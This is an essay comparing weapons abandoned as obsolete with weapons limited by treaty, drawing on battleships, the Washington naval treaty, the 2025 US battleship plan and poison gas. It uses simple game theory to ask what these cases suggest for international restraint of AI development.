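# Weapons given up because they were obsolete, weapons given up by treaty, and what both suggest about restraining AI

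## How states come to give up a weapon

States have given up many kinds of weapon, sometimes by scrapping them and sometimes just by no longer building them. In some cases they stopped wanting the weapon, and in others they agreed to do without it, though the result looks much the same from outside. Navies lost interest in battleships once aircraft could do the same work. But the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of working missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each on condition that the other did too.

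A state needs no diplomacy to give up a weapon that has become useless to it, but it will give up one it still wants only if something holds it to a bargain. Some people who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence look to this history for tools. In the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, for example, Carlsmith, an employee of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, counts the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency among the existing means of coordination between states. How far such precedents apply to AI depends partly on why states gave up the weapons.

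### When the owner stops wanting it

A weapon is obsolete when it is no longer worth its cost to its owner, whatever rivals do. It may still work well. A battleship's guns could sink a ship in 1945 just as they could in 1916, but the battleship had less added value, meaning what a weapon gives its owner beyond the next best way of doing the same job.

A weapon's added value can fall short in three ways. A better weapon may replace it, as carrier aircraft replaced the battleship. Rivals may find a countermeasure that lowers its added value, as gas masks did for poison gas. Or nobody may find a role for it, which is roughly what happened to the nuclear-powered cruise missile that the United States cancelled in 1964.

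States can also give up a weapon because it puts their own soldiers in more danger. German soldiers in the First World War carried a bayonet with a saw edge for cutting wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found carrying one. The saw edge was not useful enough to justify that risk, and an ordinary bayonet was available.

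Theorists of arms control tend to leave out states that do not want the weapon in the first place. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a formal model of one state that might arm and another that might monitor it, and assumes that the first state wants to arm. If it did not, the paper notes, there would be no need for a deal, and "We discard this uninteresting case." That is fair in a theory of agreements, but a history of abandoned weapons has to include the case. Otherwise it would credit treaties with ending the use of weapons that states would have given up anyway.

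### When the owner still wants it

Treaty restraint means giving up or limiting a weapon that a state would still want, on condition that others do the same, as in the INF Treaty. Scharre and Lamberth explain that such agreements can apply at different stages of a weapon's life: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep states from getting the underlying technology, the landmine ban forbids making and stockpiling the weapon, other treaties cap numbers, and still others restrict only use in war.

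A state can also give up a weapon unilaterally, without requiring anything of others, as the United States did when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. It is doubtful that states often do this with weapons they badly want. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did so in return, and he concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." His study covered conduct in wartime rather than the ownership of weapons, but it gives some reason to suspect that a government that gives up a weapon alone may not have had much use for it.

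States can also give up weapons through reciprocal unilateral steps, a middle course between a treaty and a lone decision in which rivals separately announce matching reductions. In 1991, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each pledged to withdraw battlefield nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling had described the method in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal *Daedalus* later reprinted (Schelling 2005). He pointed to the pause in nuclear testing that the two countries were then observing without a signed text or inspection rights. Each side probably held back because it expected the other to resume if it did, and Schelling called that expectation the main sanction behind any arms-control agreement, written or not. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed the same month. Schelling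 also thought that informal restraint needs simple limits, because two governments acting separately can both settle on "no tests" but are unlikely to settle on the same list of permitted yields and altitudes.

This three-way division is fairly standard. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to calm an arms race.

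A taboo is a shared belief that using a weapon is wrong in itself, whether or not the weapon works. The oldest example is the prohibition on poison, which dates back to ancient times and appears across regions and cultures. Scharre and Lamberth note that it is unclear why death by poison should be worse than many other deaths in war.

Whether a state gave up a weapon by treaty does not establish why it did so. States sometimes sign treaties about weapons they had no great wish for, so a signature is weak evidence that they gave anything up. Scharre and Lamberth observe that bans on carrying warfare into new places, such as Antarctica or the moon, succeeded only where weapons there had little military value. Abandonment can also end in a reversal, in which a weapon, or serious plans for it, returns after its owners abandoned it. Russia's revival of the nuclear-powered cruise missile is an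 example.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so an unchanged model can leave the frontier when stronger ones appear. AI capability restraint is a deliberate limit on what AI systems are able to do, or on how fast that grows. (Carlsmith's earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, uses "capability restraint" for the ability to impose such limits when safety requires them.) It does not include limits on how AI is used. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers one such limit, namely how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. A government could keep that promise while building the most capable systems it can.

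### A game with two states

A simple game shows exactly how obsolescence differs from treaty restraint. Two states each decide whether to build a weapon. Building it gives a state added value V and costs C. A state suffers harm L if its rival has the weapon, whether or not it has one too. In the examples below, C is 3, L is 6, and only V changes. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real weapon.

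| What the states do | Payoff to one state | With V = 2 | With V = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival does not | V − C | −1 | 2 |
| The rival builds, it does not | −L | −6 | −6 |
| Both build | V − C − L | −7 | −4 |

Suppose V = 2. If the rival holds back, the state gets −1 from building and 0 from not building. If the rival builds, the state gets −7 from building and −6 from not building. Not building is better by 1 either way. The weapon is obsolete in this case, so the state has no reason to build it even if it distrusts its rival completely, and an agreement would add nothing.

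With V = 5, building becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It gives 2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −4 instead of −6 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get −4, though each would get 0 if neither built. A state that disarms alone falls to −6, so only an agreement helps, either a treaty or matching steps that each side makes conditional on the other's.

This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used it to show that cooperation is more likely when states gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

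L, the harm a state suffers from its rival's weapon, is 6 in both columns. A state cannot reduce L by giving up its own weapon, so the harm a weapon does to others has no effect on whether its owner wants to drop it. The decision to build depends only on whether V exceeds C. This goes against the common intuition that the most terrible weapons should be the first to go. Scharre and Lamberth make a similar point from history, noting that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states keep the nuclear ones because of their military value.

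Whether an agreement is worth having depends on L, the harm a state suffers when its rival builds the weapon. If a state gains V = 5 from building, the cost of building is C = 3, and L is only 1, two states that both build get 1 each. That is better than the 0 they would get if neither built, so neither would want a ban. The dilemma arises only when V exceeds C, so that each state gains by building, and L exceeds V − C, so that both are worse off when both build than when neither does.

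The game also helps explain reversal. Suppose good masks cut V, the added value of a gas, from 5 to 2. Both states lose interest without negotiating. If a chemist then finds an agent that gets through the masks, V rises again and so does the temptation. States leave an obsolete weapon alone for as long as V stays below C. When a treaty restrains them, V is above C the whole time, so something other than low value must hold them back.

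### When an agreement holds

Verification is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. It can involve inspectors, spies or satellites, and for large objects, spies and satellites may be enough. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are big and do not look like anything civilian.

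How good does verification have to be? Let the two states agree not to build the weapon with V = 5, and let the agreement run for two periods, with benefits, costs and harms arising in each. A state that complies alongside a rival that complies gets 0. A state that builds in secret gets 2 in the first period. Call p the chance that the rival detects this and builds its own weapon in the second period. If the rival misses it, the cheat collects another 2 and ends with 4. If the rival catches it and builds, the second period pays −4 and the cheat ends with −2. On average cheating pays

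4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p.

The expected payoff from cheating is worse than the 0 from complying only if p, the chance that a rival catches and answers a violation, exceeds 2/3. If p were 1/2, the rival could not rely on the agreement, even if the other state had signed it sincerely.

In general, the threshold for p is 2(V − C)/L. A more tempting weapon therefore needs closer monitoring, while a more harmful one needs less because a cheat loses more when the rival responds. If L doubles to 12, p need only exceed 1/3. With V = 7 and L = 6, the threshold is 4/3, so no verification could be good enough, because the gain in the first period outweighs even certain punishment in the second. That result depends heavily on the short horizon. If the weapon with V = 7 brought its payoffs over ten periods, with one chance of detection after the first, the threshold would be about 0.74. In Coe and Vaynman's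 model, which has no last period and lets one side reward the other for complying, monitoring need never be perfect, provided that it reveals nothing else of military use. They attribute the rarity of arms control to monitoring that does reveal such information.

Using only two periods makes the agreement look stronger than it should in one respect. The calculation has each state choose once, at the start, between complying and cheating. A more calculating state would comply at first and build the weapon in the last period, when no punishment can follow. Under a treaty with no fixed end, it would not know in advance which period was the last.

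The definition of p deliberately includes the rival's response as well as its discovery of the cheating. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation there would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. The game allows only for restoration, in which the rival builds what it would have built without an agreement, and this at least makes the threat believable. If the rival also imposed sanctions worth 2, the expected payoff from cheating would be 4 − 8p, and the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called that question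 the fundamental one about compliance.

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) derives the paradoxical result that states will use verification technology less often the better it is. Presumably a state that expects to be caught cheats less, so its rival has less reason to check. It is therefore hard to tell from a record of few inspections how well verification is working.

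### What the game leaves out

The game's payoffs leave out morality, so a state in the game never gives up a weapon because of what the weapon would do to other people, but some real actors do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to collect cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up because it would have harmed others. A taboo might be included in the game as a lower payoff for building, though that seems a poor description of people who refuse to weigh the gains against the harms.

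The game also leaves out domestic politics. It models the state as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. In a real government, the air force may want a missile that the treasury does not, and a weapon can be kept after it stops being useful because a factory depends on it.

States can also be wrong about V, and this may matter most for new weapons. Scharre and Lamberth note that states are reluctant to give up a capability whose military value they do not yet know. Suppose both states believe that V is 5 when it is really 2. Both build, and both end at −7, which is worse than the outcome of the true prisoner's dilemma. A good test programme or a frank general could do as much as a treaty to prevent this.

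The game also assumes that a weapon harms only the other side. Carlsmith doubts that this holds for advanced AI, because the builder could lose control of it. A fixed harm to the builder would simply count against V, but the harm may depend on what the rival does. In Carlsmith's made-up example, the risk of human extinction is 60% if the rival builds superintelligence first, 50% if you do, and 10% if neither of you rushes. You then have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you may well choose to hold back voluntarily. This is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters pursue a stag together if they trust one another and otherwise chase hares. An agreement is easier to keep in this situation because neither side wants to cheat as long as it expects the other to comply. Both sides must still believe in the danger,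 though, and Carlsmith concedes that an actor who thinks the risk is unreal would rush regardless and see no point in a joint slowdown.

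## Battleships, limited by treaty and then replaced by aircraft

In 1922 five navies agreed by treaty to stop building battleships, though most of their admirals still wanted them. They resumed when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. They stopped again during the Second World War, without a treaty, because aircraft could do the work better. No navy has started building a battleship since 1945, though the United States announced in December 2025 that it intends to.

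### Why navies raced to build them

A battleship was a large armoured warship with the heaviest guns afloat, built mainly to sink other battleships. The side that won could blockade the enemy's coast, protect its own merchant ships and land troops, since smaller warships could rarely resist battleships in daylight. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own. This erased much of Britain's lead, and Germany took the opportunity to compete with Britain in building battleships.

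The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 why a small lead in numbers might matter so much. Suppose two fleets of A and B identical ships fire at each other, and every ship destroys enemy ships at the same rate k. Then A shrinks at the rate kB and B shrinks at the rate kA, so A² − B² stays constant. Ten ships that meet six will win with √(100 − 36) = 8 left, losing only two. Real battles were much messier, but naval staffs reasoned along similar lines. The Japanese navy had decided before the First World War that it needed 70% of American strength to have a fair chance near its own waters.

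By 1921 the United States was building ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Battlecruisers had a battleship's guns but were faster and had thinner armour, and the term "capital ship" covers both types. Japan planned a fleet of eight of each and was spending about a third of its national budget on the navy. Britain had ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each. Since a new battleship was useful mainly against the rival's battleships, the navies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which those that built at the same pace spent heavily and ended up with about the same relative strength as before.

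### The Washington treaty of 1922

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing to halt construction of capital ships and scrap specific ships, which he named. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. It let each country keep a list of named capital ships and required the three largest navies to dispose of all their others, finished or not (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). It also capped the total tonnage of replacement ships each navy could build.

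| Country | Capital ships kept | Cap on capital-ship replacement (tons) | Cap on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three caps give the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, so the United States and Britain would eventually have room for fifteen ships of the largest size and Japan for nine. The treaty also imposed a building holiday, which barred the signatories from laying down capital ships until ten years after 12 November 1921, with a few listed exceptions such as two new ships for Britain. A country had six months to remove the guns and ammunition from a condemned ship, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn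 it into a target.

Japan accepted three-fifths partly because the head of its delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in mutual cuts. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he reasoned that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. Japan also got a freeze on new American and British bases across much of the western Pacific, and without those bases a larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting there. It probably helped that American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew how far Japan would give way.

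The United States did well from the treaty. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, the country's gains included nominal parity with Britain and the end of a financially unsustainable arms race.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each party had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship and what the ship's tonnage and main dimensions would be. This was good enough for counting ships, since a battleship takes years to build on an open slipway, and it is what one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's reasoning about warships.

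Weight was harder to check. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the treaty measured a ship's weight without fuel, after the United States objected to counting any of it. Foreign observers could not determine that weight by looking at the ship. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit. Iklé asked what happens after a violation is detected, and in this case Britain did not make an issue of it.

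### Where the effort went instead

Navies that could not build battleships put their money and designers into what the treaty still allowed. Aircraft carriers had their own allowance, about a quarter of the capital-ship tonnage for the three largest navies. A carrier could normally weigh up to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons and use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga into carriers. Japan chose the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi, and when an earthquake wrecked Amagi in 1923, it converted the battleship Kaga instead.

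Naval Gazing explains that the negotiators limited most carriers to ten 8-inch guns so that nobody could put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier. They were less careful about cruisers, which could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches but could be built in any number. All five navies soon built cruisers at both limits, which left designers little weight for armour. France's first two, Duquesne and Tourville, had virtually no protection.

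Japan found another gap in the definition of a carrier, which covered only ships above 10,000 tons. It designed the carrier Ryujo at 8,000 tons so that the ship would not count against the total. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that gap and capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. It also set a separate, tighter limit on cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built the large Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and later replaced them with 8-inch guns. Designers built right up to each new limit, and AI developers would be able to do the same under any cap that relies on a measure they can game.

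### The collapse of the system

The London treaty extended the building holiday for capital ships. Under the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, the parties agreed not to lay down replacements from 1931 to 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to retire nine older ships between them, leaving them with fifteen, fifteen and nine capital ships respectively.

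By then Japan's navy resented the ratio and wanted equality. The Washington treaty let any party end it from 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice at the end of December 1934. Its designers had already begun work on a giant battleship, but Japan did not lay the keel of Yamato until November 1937, when no limit applied to it. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan thus kept the rule on capital ships while the treaty bound it and prepared for when it no longer would, much like the calculating state in the two-period game. American intelligence knew that Japan was building very large battleships but believed for most of the war that they had 16-inch guns.

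Britain, France and the United States tried to preserve some limits with a second London treaty in March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and cut the largest gun to 14 inches. The text at the National Library of New Zealand includes a proviso that returned the gun limit to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers stayed out. Japan did, so the 16-inch limit applied, and in 1938 the remaining parties raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. Britain had already committed itself to 14-inch guns for its next five battleships, among them Prince of Wales, but the United States had time to switch to 16-inch guns.

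Every country that could afford battleships went back to building them. The United States completed ten between 1941 and 1944, Britain five during the war and a sixth in 1946, and Japan two. Germany, France and Italy also built new ones.

### Aircraft take over the battleship's work

Battleships could hit each other from up to about 15 miles away, while carrier aircraft could attack from more than ten times that distance. Three attacks show how vulnerable this made battleships.

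| Attack | Aircraft sent | Distance | Result | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taranto, November 1940 | 21 | about 170 miles | 3 Italian battleships disabled, 1 for good | 2 |
| Off Malaya, December 1941 | about 85 | about 400 miles | Prince of Wales and Repulse sunk | 3 or 4 |
| Yamato, April 1945 | about 380 | over 200 miles | Yamato sunk | 10 |

At Taranto, the British attacked at night in slow biplanes while the Italian ships were at anchor, so the losses could be blamed on the ships being in harbour. The action off Malaya was stronger evidence that battleships were vulnerable to aircraft, because Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse were manoeuvring at sea and firing back. They were the first capital ships sunk in those conditions by aircraft alone, though neither had fighter cover. The sinkings killed 840 men. Yamato also had no air cover when it left on a one-way mission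 to Okinawa. It sank after about two hours of attacks, with the loss of roughly 3,000 of its crew, before it could get within range of an American battleship.

Aircraft replaced battleships gradually. In June 1940 two German battleships caught the British carrier Glorious off Norway while none of its aircraft were in the air, and sank it with gunfire. Aircraft of the time were also much less useful in the dark. Off Guadalcanal in November 1942, the American battleship Washington wrecked the Japanese Kirishima at close range at night, in the kind of fight navies had built battleships for. By 1944 battleships had few such chances, because carriers had more aircraft and better radar.

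Battleships were still useful for shore bombardment. American battleships shelled targets in Korea and Vietnam, and in the 1980s the US Navy returned all four Iowa-class ships to service with cruise missiles added. Missouri and Wisconsin fired on Iraqi positions along the coast of Kuwait in 1991, and Missouri, the last in service, retired in March 1992. Battleships stayed useful for almost fifty years after they became obsolete because keeping an existing ship costs much less than building one. Shore bombardment was enough reason to keep the old ships, though not to build new ones.

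### Did the treaty hasten the carrier?

The treaty clearly helped American carrier aviation in one way, by letting the US Navy convert two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which joined the fleet in 1927. The Navy's only earlier carrier was Langley, a slow converted coal ship, and Congress would hardly have paid for two 33,000-ton carriers from scratch. In a fleet exercise in January 1929, Saratoga broke away from the main force and launched a mock strike on the Panama Canal that impressed many officers.

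Yet Britain signed the same treaty, had more experience of carriers than anyone in 1922, and still fell behind. The naval historians Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles compared the two navies and attributed much of the difference to organisation. The US Navy had its own aviation bureau from 1921 and tested ideas in war games and fleet exercises, whereas Britain had handed its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force in 1918. The treaty's cap on carriers does not seem to have held the Americans back much, at least before the late 1930s. They did not use up their allowance until Wasp, which they began in 1936 and kept small to fit the remaining tonnage.

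The treaty therefore probably gave two navies a pair of large carriers each, several years early. Stronger aircraft engines mattered at least as much, and they would have been developed without the treaty.

### Did it restrain only a weapon in decline?

If battleships were already becoming obsolete in 1922, the treaty's signatories gave up little, and the treaty is a poor precedent for giving up something valuable. There was some evidence of this at the time. In July 1921 American bombers under Brigadier General Billy Mitchell sank the captured German battleship Ostfriesland off Virginia. But the ship was at anchor, with no crew to shoot back or control the flooding, and a board of senior American officers concluded that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet.

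The treaty's terms also indicate that its negotiators had considered aircraft and expected the battleship to survive them. They allowed the three largest navies almost four tons of capital ship for every ton of carrier, and classed existing carriers as experimental. They also let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an old battleship to protect it from air and submarine attack.

The ships that navies ordered after 1936 are better evidence than their admirals' statements that they did not yet think the battleship obsolete. They were free to spend the money on carriers, and they did build more of those, but they also ordered the largest battleships in their history, including Japan's Yamato. David Evans and Mark Peattie, historians of the Japanese navy, write that it planned until 1941 for one decisive gun battle, in which submarines and aircraft would wear the Americans down before the battleships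 finished them off.

So the second claim misdescribes what the signatories thought they were giving up. For about fourteen years, the treaty restrained a weapon they wanted. Money explains part of that restraint, because parliaments would probably have cut the 1921 programmes anyway, though perhaps not evenly and certainly not to an agreed ratio.

The claim has more force for the late 1930s, when the battleship's added value was dropping faster than most of its builders realised. Extending the holiday to 1945 would have saved all of them a great deal of money without much reducing their fighting power. But they could not know this, and Japan in particular would have seen such an offer as an attempt to keep it inferior.

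### The American plan of 2025

On 22 December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleship, with USS Defiant as the first. *Trump Announces New Class of Battleship* (Olay, 2025) reports that, according to the Navy, the ships would be 30,000 to 40,000 tons and carry missiles, railguns and lasers, and the Navy would eventually have 20 to 25 of them. The current plan is for 15 nuclear-powered ships.

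The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *The Navy's New Battleship Program*, estimated that those 15 ships would cost about $275 billion in 2026 dollars through 2056. The first would cost $23.4 billion and the other fourteen an average of $18 billion each, according to Breaking Defense's *First Trump-class battleship could cost more than $23B*. These figures assume a 35,000-ton ship. At 41,000 tons, the top of the Navy's range, the first would cost 16% more, or about $27 billion.

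The Navy's estimate for all 15 ships is $157 billion. Roza (2026) points out in *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier* that this figure leaves out nuclear propulsion, which the Navy chose later. The Congressional Budget Office put a conventionally powered fleet at $243 billion, so the reactors account for only $32 billion of the $118 billion gap between the Navy's estimate and the office's estimate for a nuclear fleet. The office also expects shipbuilding wages and material costs to rise faster than general inflation. It had no finished design to price, so it estimated cost from weight. According to ExecutiveGov, it multiplied the empty ship's estimated 28,000 tons by the average cost per ton of the lead ships of three earlier classes. The office calls its estimates highly uncertain.

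The main argument for the ships is firepower. John Phelan, then Navy secretary, said that a ship should not only shoot down incoming missiles but also "reach out and kill the archers". The Congressional Budget Office agrees that this would be the most heavily armed surface warship the Navy has ever built, with hypersonic and nuclear cruise missiles alongside the usual kinds. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argued that the ships would help restore deterrence, and Trump promised thousands of jobs. Sisk (2026), in *China calls Trump battleship ‘easier target’ amid mixed US reception*, reported that some analysts suspected the proposal was really meant to spur American shipbuilders into action. China's remark that the ship would be an "easier target" is weak evidence, since a rival would want to belittle the ship whether or not it was worried.

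A more serious objection is that the plan puts too much in one hull. The Navy has been trying to spread its missiles over many ships that share targeting data, so that the loss of one matters less. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) told Congress that the previous shipbuilding plan would in time distribute firepower among more ships. Mark Cancian's *The Golden Fleet’s Battleship Will Never Sail*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of a current destroyer at $2.8 billion. At that price, an average battleship would cost as much as six destroyers, and an enemy would have to find and hit only one ship to put that whole investment out of action.

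Lanchester's arithmetic favoured concentrating ships because their guns had to be close together to fire at the same target. Missiles with ranges of hundreds of miles let ships that are far apart attack the same target.

The other main objection is that the United States may not have the shipyards. Only one yard, Newport News in Virginia, is certified to build nuclear-powered surface ships, and it is already late on three aircraft carriers. Final assembly of battleships there would delay the carriers further. By 2035, the plan would require the industry to produce more than twice the tonnage of large surface warships that the previous plan did. Bela reported in *Will ‘Trump-class’ battleship be a sitting duck for Chinese carrier-killer missiles?* that a congressional committee had raised the same worry about nuclear shipyards and asked for a detailed review.

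Congress split roughly by chamber over the $1 billion the Navy wanted in fiscal 2027 for early purchases. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee voted 30 to 26 to keep the money. Its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, had wanted the Navy to buy autonomous drone ships instead (Breaking Defense, 2026). The committee did ask for a report on how the Navy would manage another nuclear-powered vessel (Salem, 2026, *House authorizers retain battleship funding, but want nuclear-power report*).

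House appropriators also kept the $1 billion. But they required the Navy secretary to certify that the combat systems were mature, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Add Restrictions And Reporting Requirement To Battleship, Reject Cut*. In their report, which The Cipher Brief quoted, they complained that the Navy had not settled the design.

The Senate Armed Services Committee, however, removed the $1 billion, McDougall (2026) reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*. In its stopgap spending bill, the Senate then rejected a White House request for the same amount, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

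The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) observed that opposition to the battleship had already been growing in both parties. Later that month, Outlook India's *Trump-Class Battleships* (2026) reported that the Senate was moving to cut the early funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its new spending bill, does not list the battleship among the ships to be funded. The naval commentator CDR Salamander called the battleship "a dead program walking" in *So, the Defense Appropriations Bill Just Dropped* (2026).

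Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported on 25 November that the White House was again asking for battleship money in the next stopgap funding bill, with a deadline of 11 December. Walsh (2026) argues in *Some of Trump's defense priorities are likely to die* that the ship faces opposition in both the outgoing and the incoming Congress. Congress had not held a final vote by early December.

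Under the 1922 definition, the new ships would be the same weapon that navies abandoned, because any warship above 10,000 tons that was not a carrier counted as a capital ship. Cancian still thinks "battleship" is the wrong word. He expects the new ships to have no heavy armour and to carry 5-inch guns, which fire shells of about 55 pounds, while an Iowa's 16-inch guns fired shells of over 2,000 pounds. He expects an Iowa would easily win a fight at a range of a few miles, though the new ship could attack from hundreds of miles away.

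The ship is therefore closer to a very large destroyer, and it replaces the DDG(X), a destroyer the Navy had been planning. Calling the plan a reversal would be misleading, because nobody proposes that ships go back to fighting each other with guns. Destroyers, submarines and drone ships could carry many of the same missiles, so the new ship's added value depends on whether one expensive vessel would do that job better than several cheaper ones.

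## Why most armies stopped using poison gas

Germany, France, Britain and other countries used poison gas heavily in the First World War, but most of the world's armies have not used it in battle since. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, observed that machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines were also first used on a large scale in that war and soon became standard equipment. Gas, however, was used in only a few of the 200 or so wars that followed. No single invention replaced it the way the carrier replaced the battleship. Between the wars, gas faced a cheap countermeasure, a treaty, a taboo and the threat of retaliation, and scholars disagree about which of these mattered most.

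Lethal chemical agents include choking gases such as chlorine, blister agents such as mustard gas, and nerve agents such as sarin. Riot-control agents, such as the tear gas CS, irritate the eyes and lungs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines riot-control agents as chemicals outside its control lists whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends, and it lets police use them. A riot-control agent counts as a banned chemical weapon once an army uses it as a method of warfare, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2025), which oversees the convention.

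### The argument that gas is not worth using

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a 2020 post on his blog ACOUP, that the leading armies gave up gas because it does not work well enough for them. At school he had been taught that the world had become too moral to use it. His argument covers lethal agents on the battlefield, not tear gas.

Devereaux starts from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's account of how armies adapted to modern firepower. By 1918 artillery and machine guns could destroy almost anything that stayed in view, so the successful armies learnt to hide, spread out and keep moving, with junior officers making many of the decisions. Biddle calls this the modern system. It needs a lot of training and equipment, and a government that trusts its officers. Armies that cannot manage it, which Devereaux calls static, tend to dig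 in. They usually lose badly to modern ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, by Devereaux's figures, the American-led coalition had 292 soldiers killed in action and Iraq more than 25,000.

Gas suits the modern system badly because it can contaminate the ground that an attacking army wants to cross, making it harder for the army to break through and keep advancing.

Protection against gas is also cheap, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Devereaux puts a current American gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at a little less, while a soldier's rifle costs around $700. Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, wrote that a mask, suit, gloves and overboots together give essentially complete protection against every known agent. He thought this explained why nearly all modern armies issue masks but few have bothered to acquire gas.

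Devereaux then tests the added value of gas by comparing it with the next best weapon. Gas can kill, but an army can buy, store and fire ordinary explosives instead, which do more damage to a protected enemy. Gas would work better against a static army without masks, but a modern army can beat such an enemy without it. That leaves gas useful to weak armies fighting each other and to governments that want to terrorise civilians.

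Gas can be useful without hurting anyone, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks and suits. Wearing the full American outfit was like adding 10 degrees Fahrenheit to the weather, and in the heat soldiers had to slow down or risk collapse. But Meselson reported that in cool or temperate conditions, trained units did about as well in exercises with the gear as without it. Planners expecting a war in central Europe therefore could not count on much of an advantage.

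### The record of the First World War

Gas caused about one million casualties in the First World War, including 90,000 deaths, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018). About 425,000 of those casualties were Russian, largely because Russian troops lacked protective gear. Meselson attributes to gas about 3% of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front, where masks were common. Mustard gas caused more casualties than any other agent, but it killed only 2–3% of the American and British soldiers it injured.

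Gas and high explosive were closer in effectiveness than Devereaux suggests. He says the artillery figures show "very clearly" that a ton of high explosive did more than a ton of gas. Meselson used German ammunition records and British casualty figures for 1917 and 1918, and found that gas shells and explosive shells caused roughly equal numbers of casualties. Gas looks considerably more effective in American records, but a US Army medical study of 1926 attributed most of the recorded gas cases to malingering.

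Casualties are a poor measure of military value, though. Germany introduced mustard gas in 1917, and the Allies had almost none of their own until the last weeks of the war. Protective clothing was poor and scarce, so for over a year Germany had a near monopoly on a weapon the Allies could only partly defend against. Yet Meselson found no evident effect on the course of the fighting. Gas mostly hurt men in fixed positions, and commanders relied on machine guns and artillery to stop advancing troops.

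### Retaliation, taboo and military habit

The main rival explanation is fear of retaliation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its possession. Most great powers ratified it but reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. The United States and Japan did not ratify it until the 1970s.

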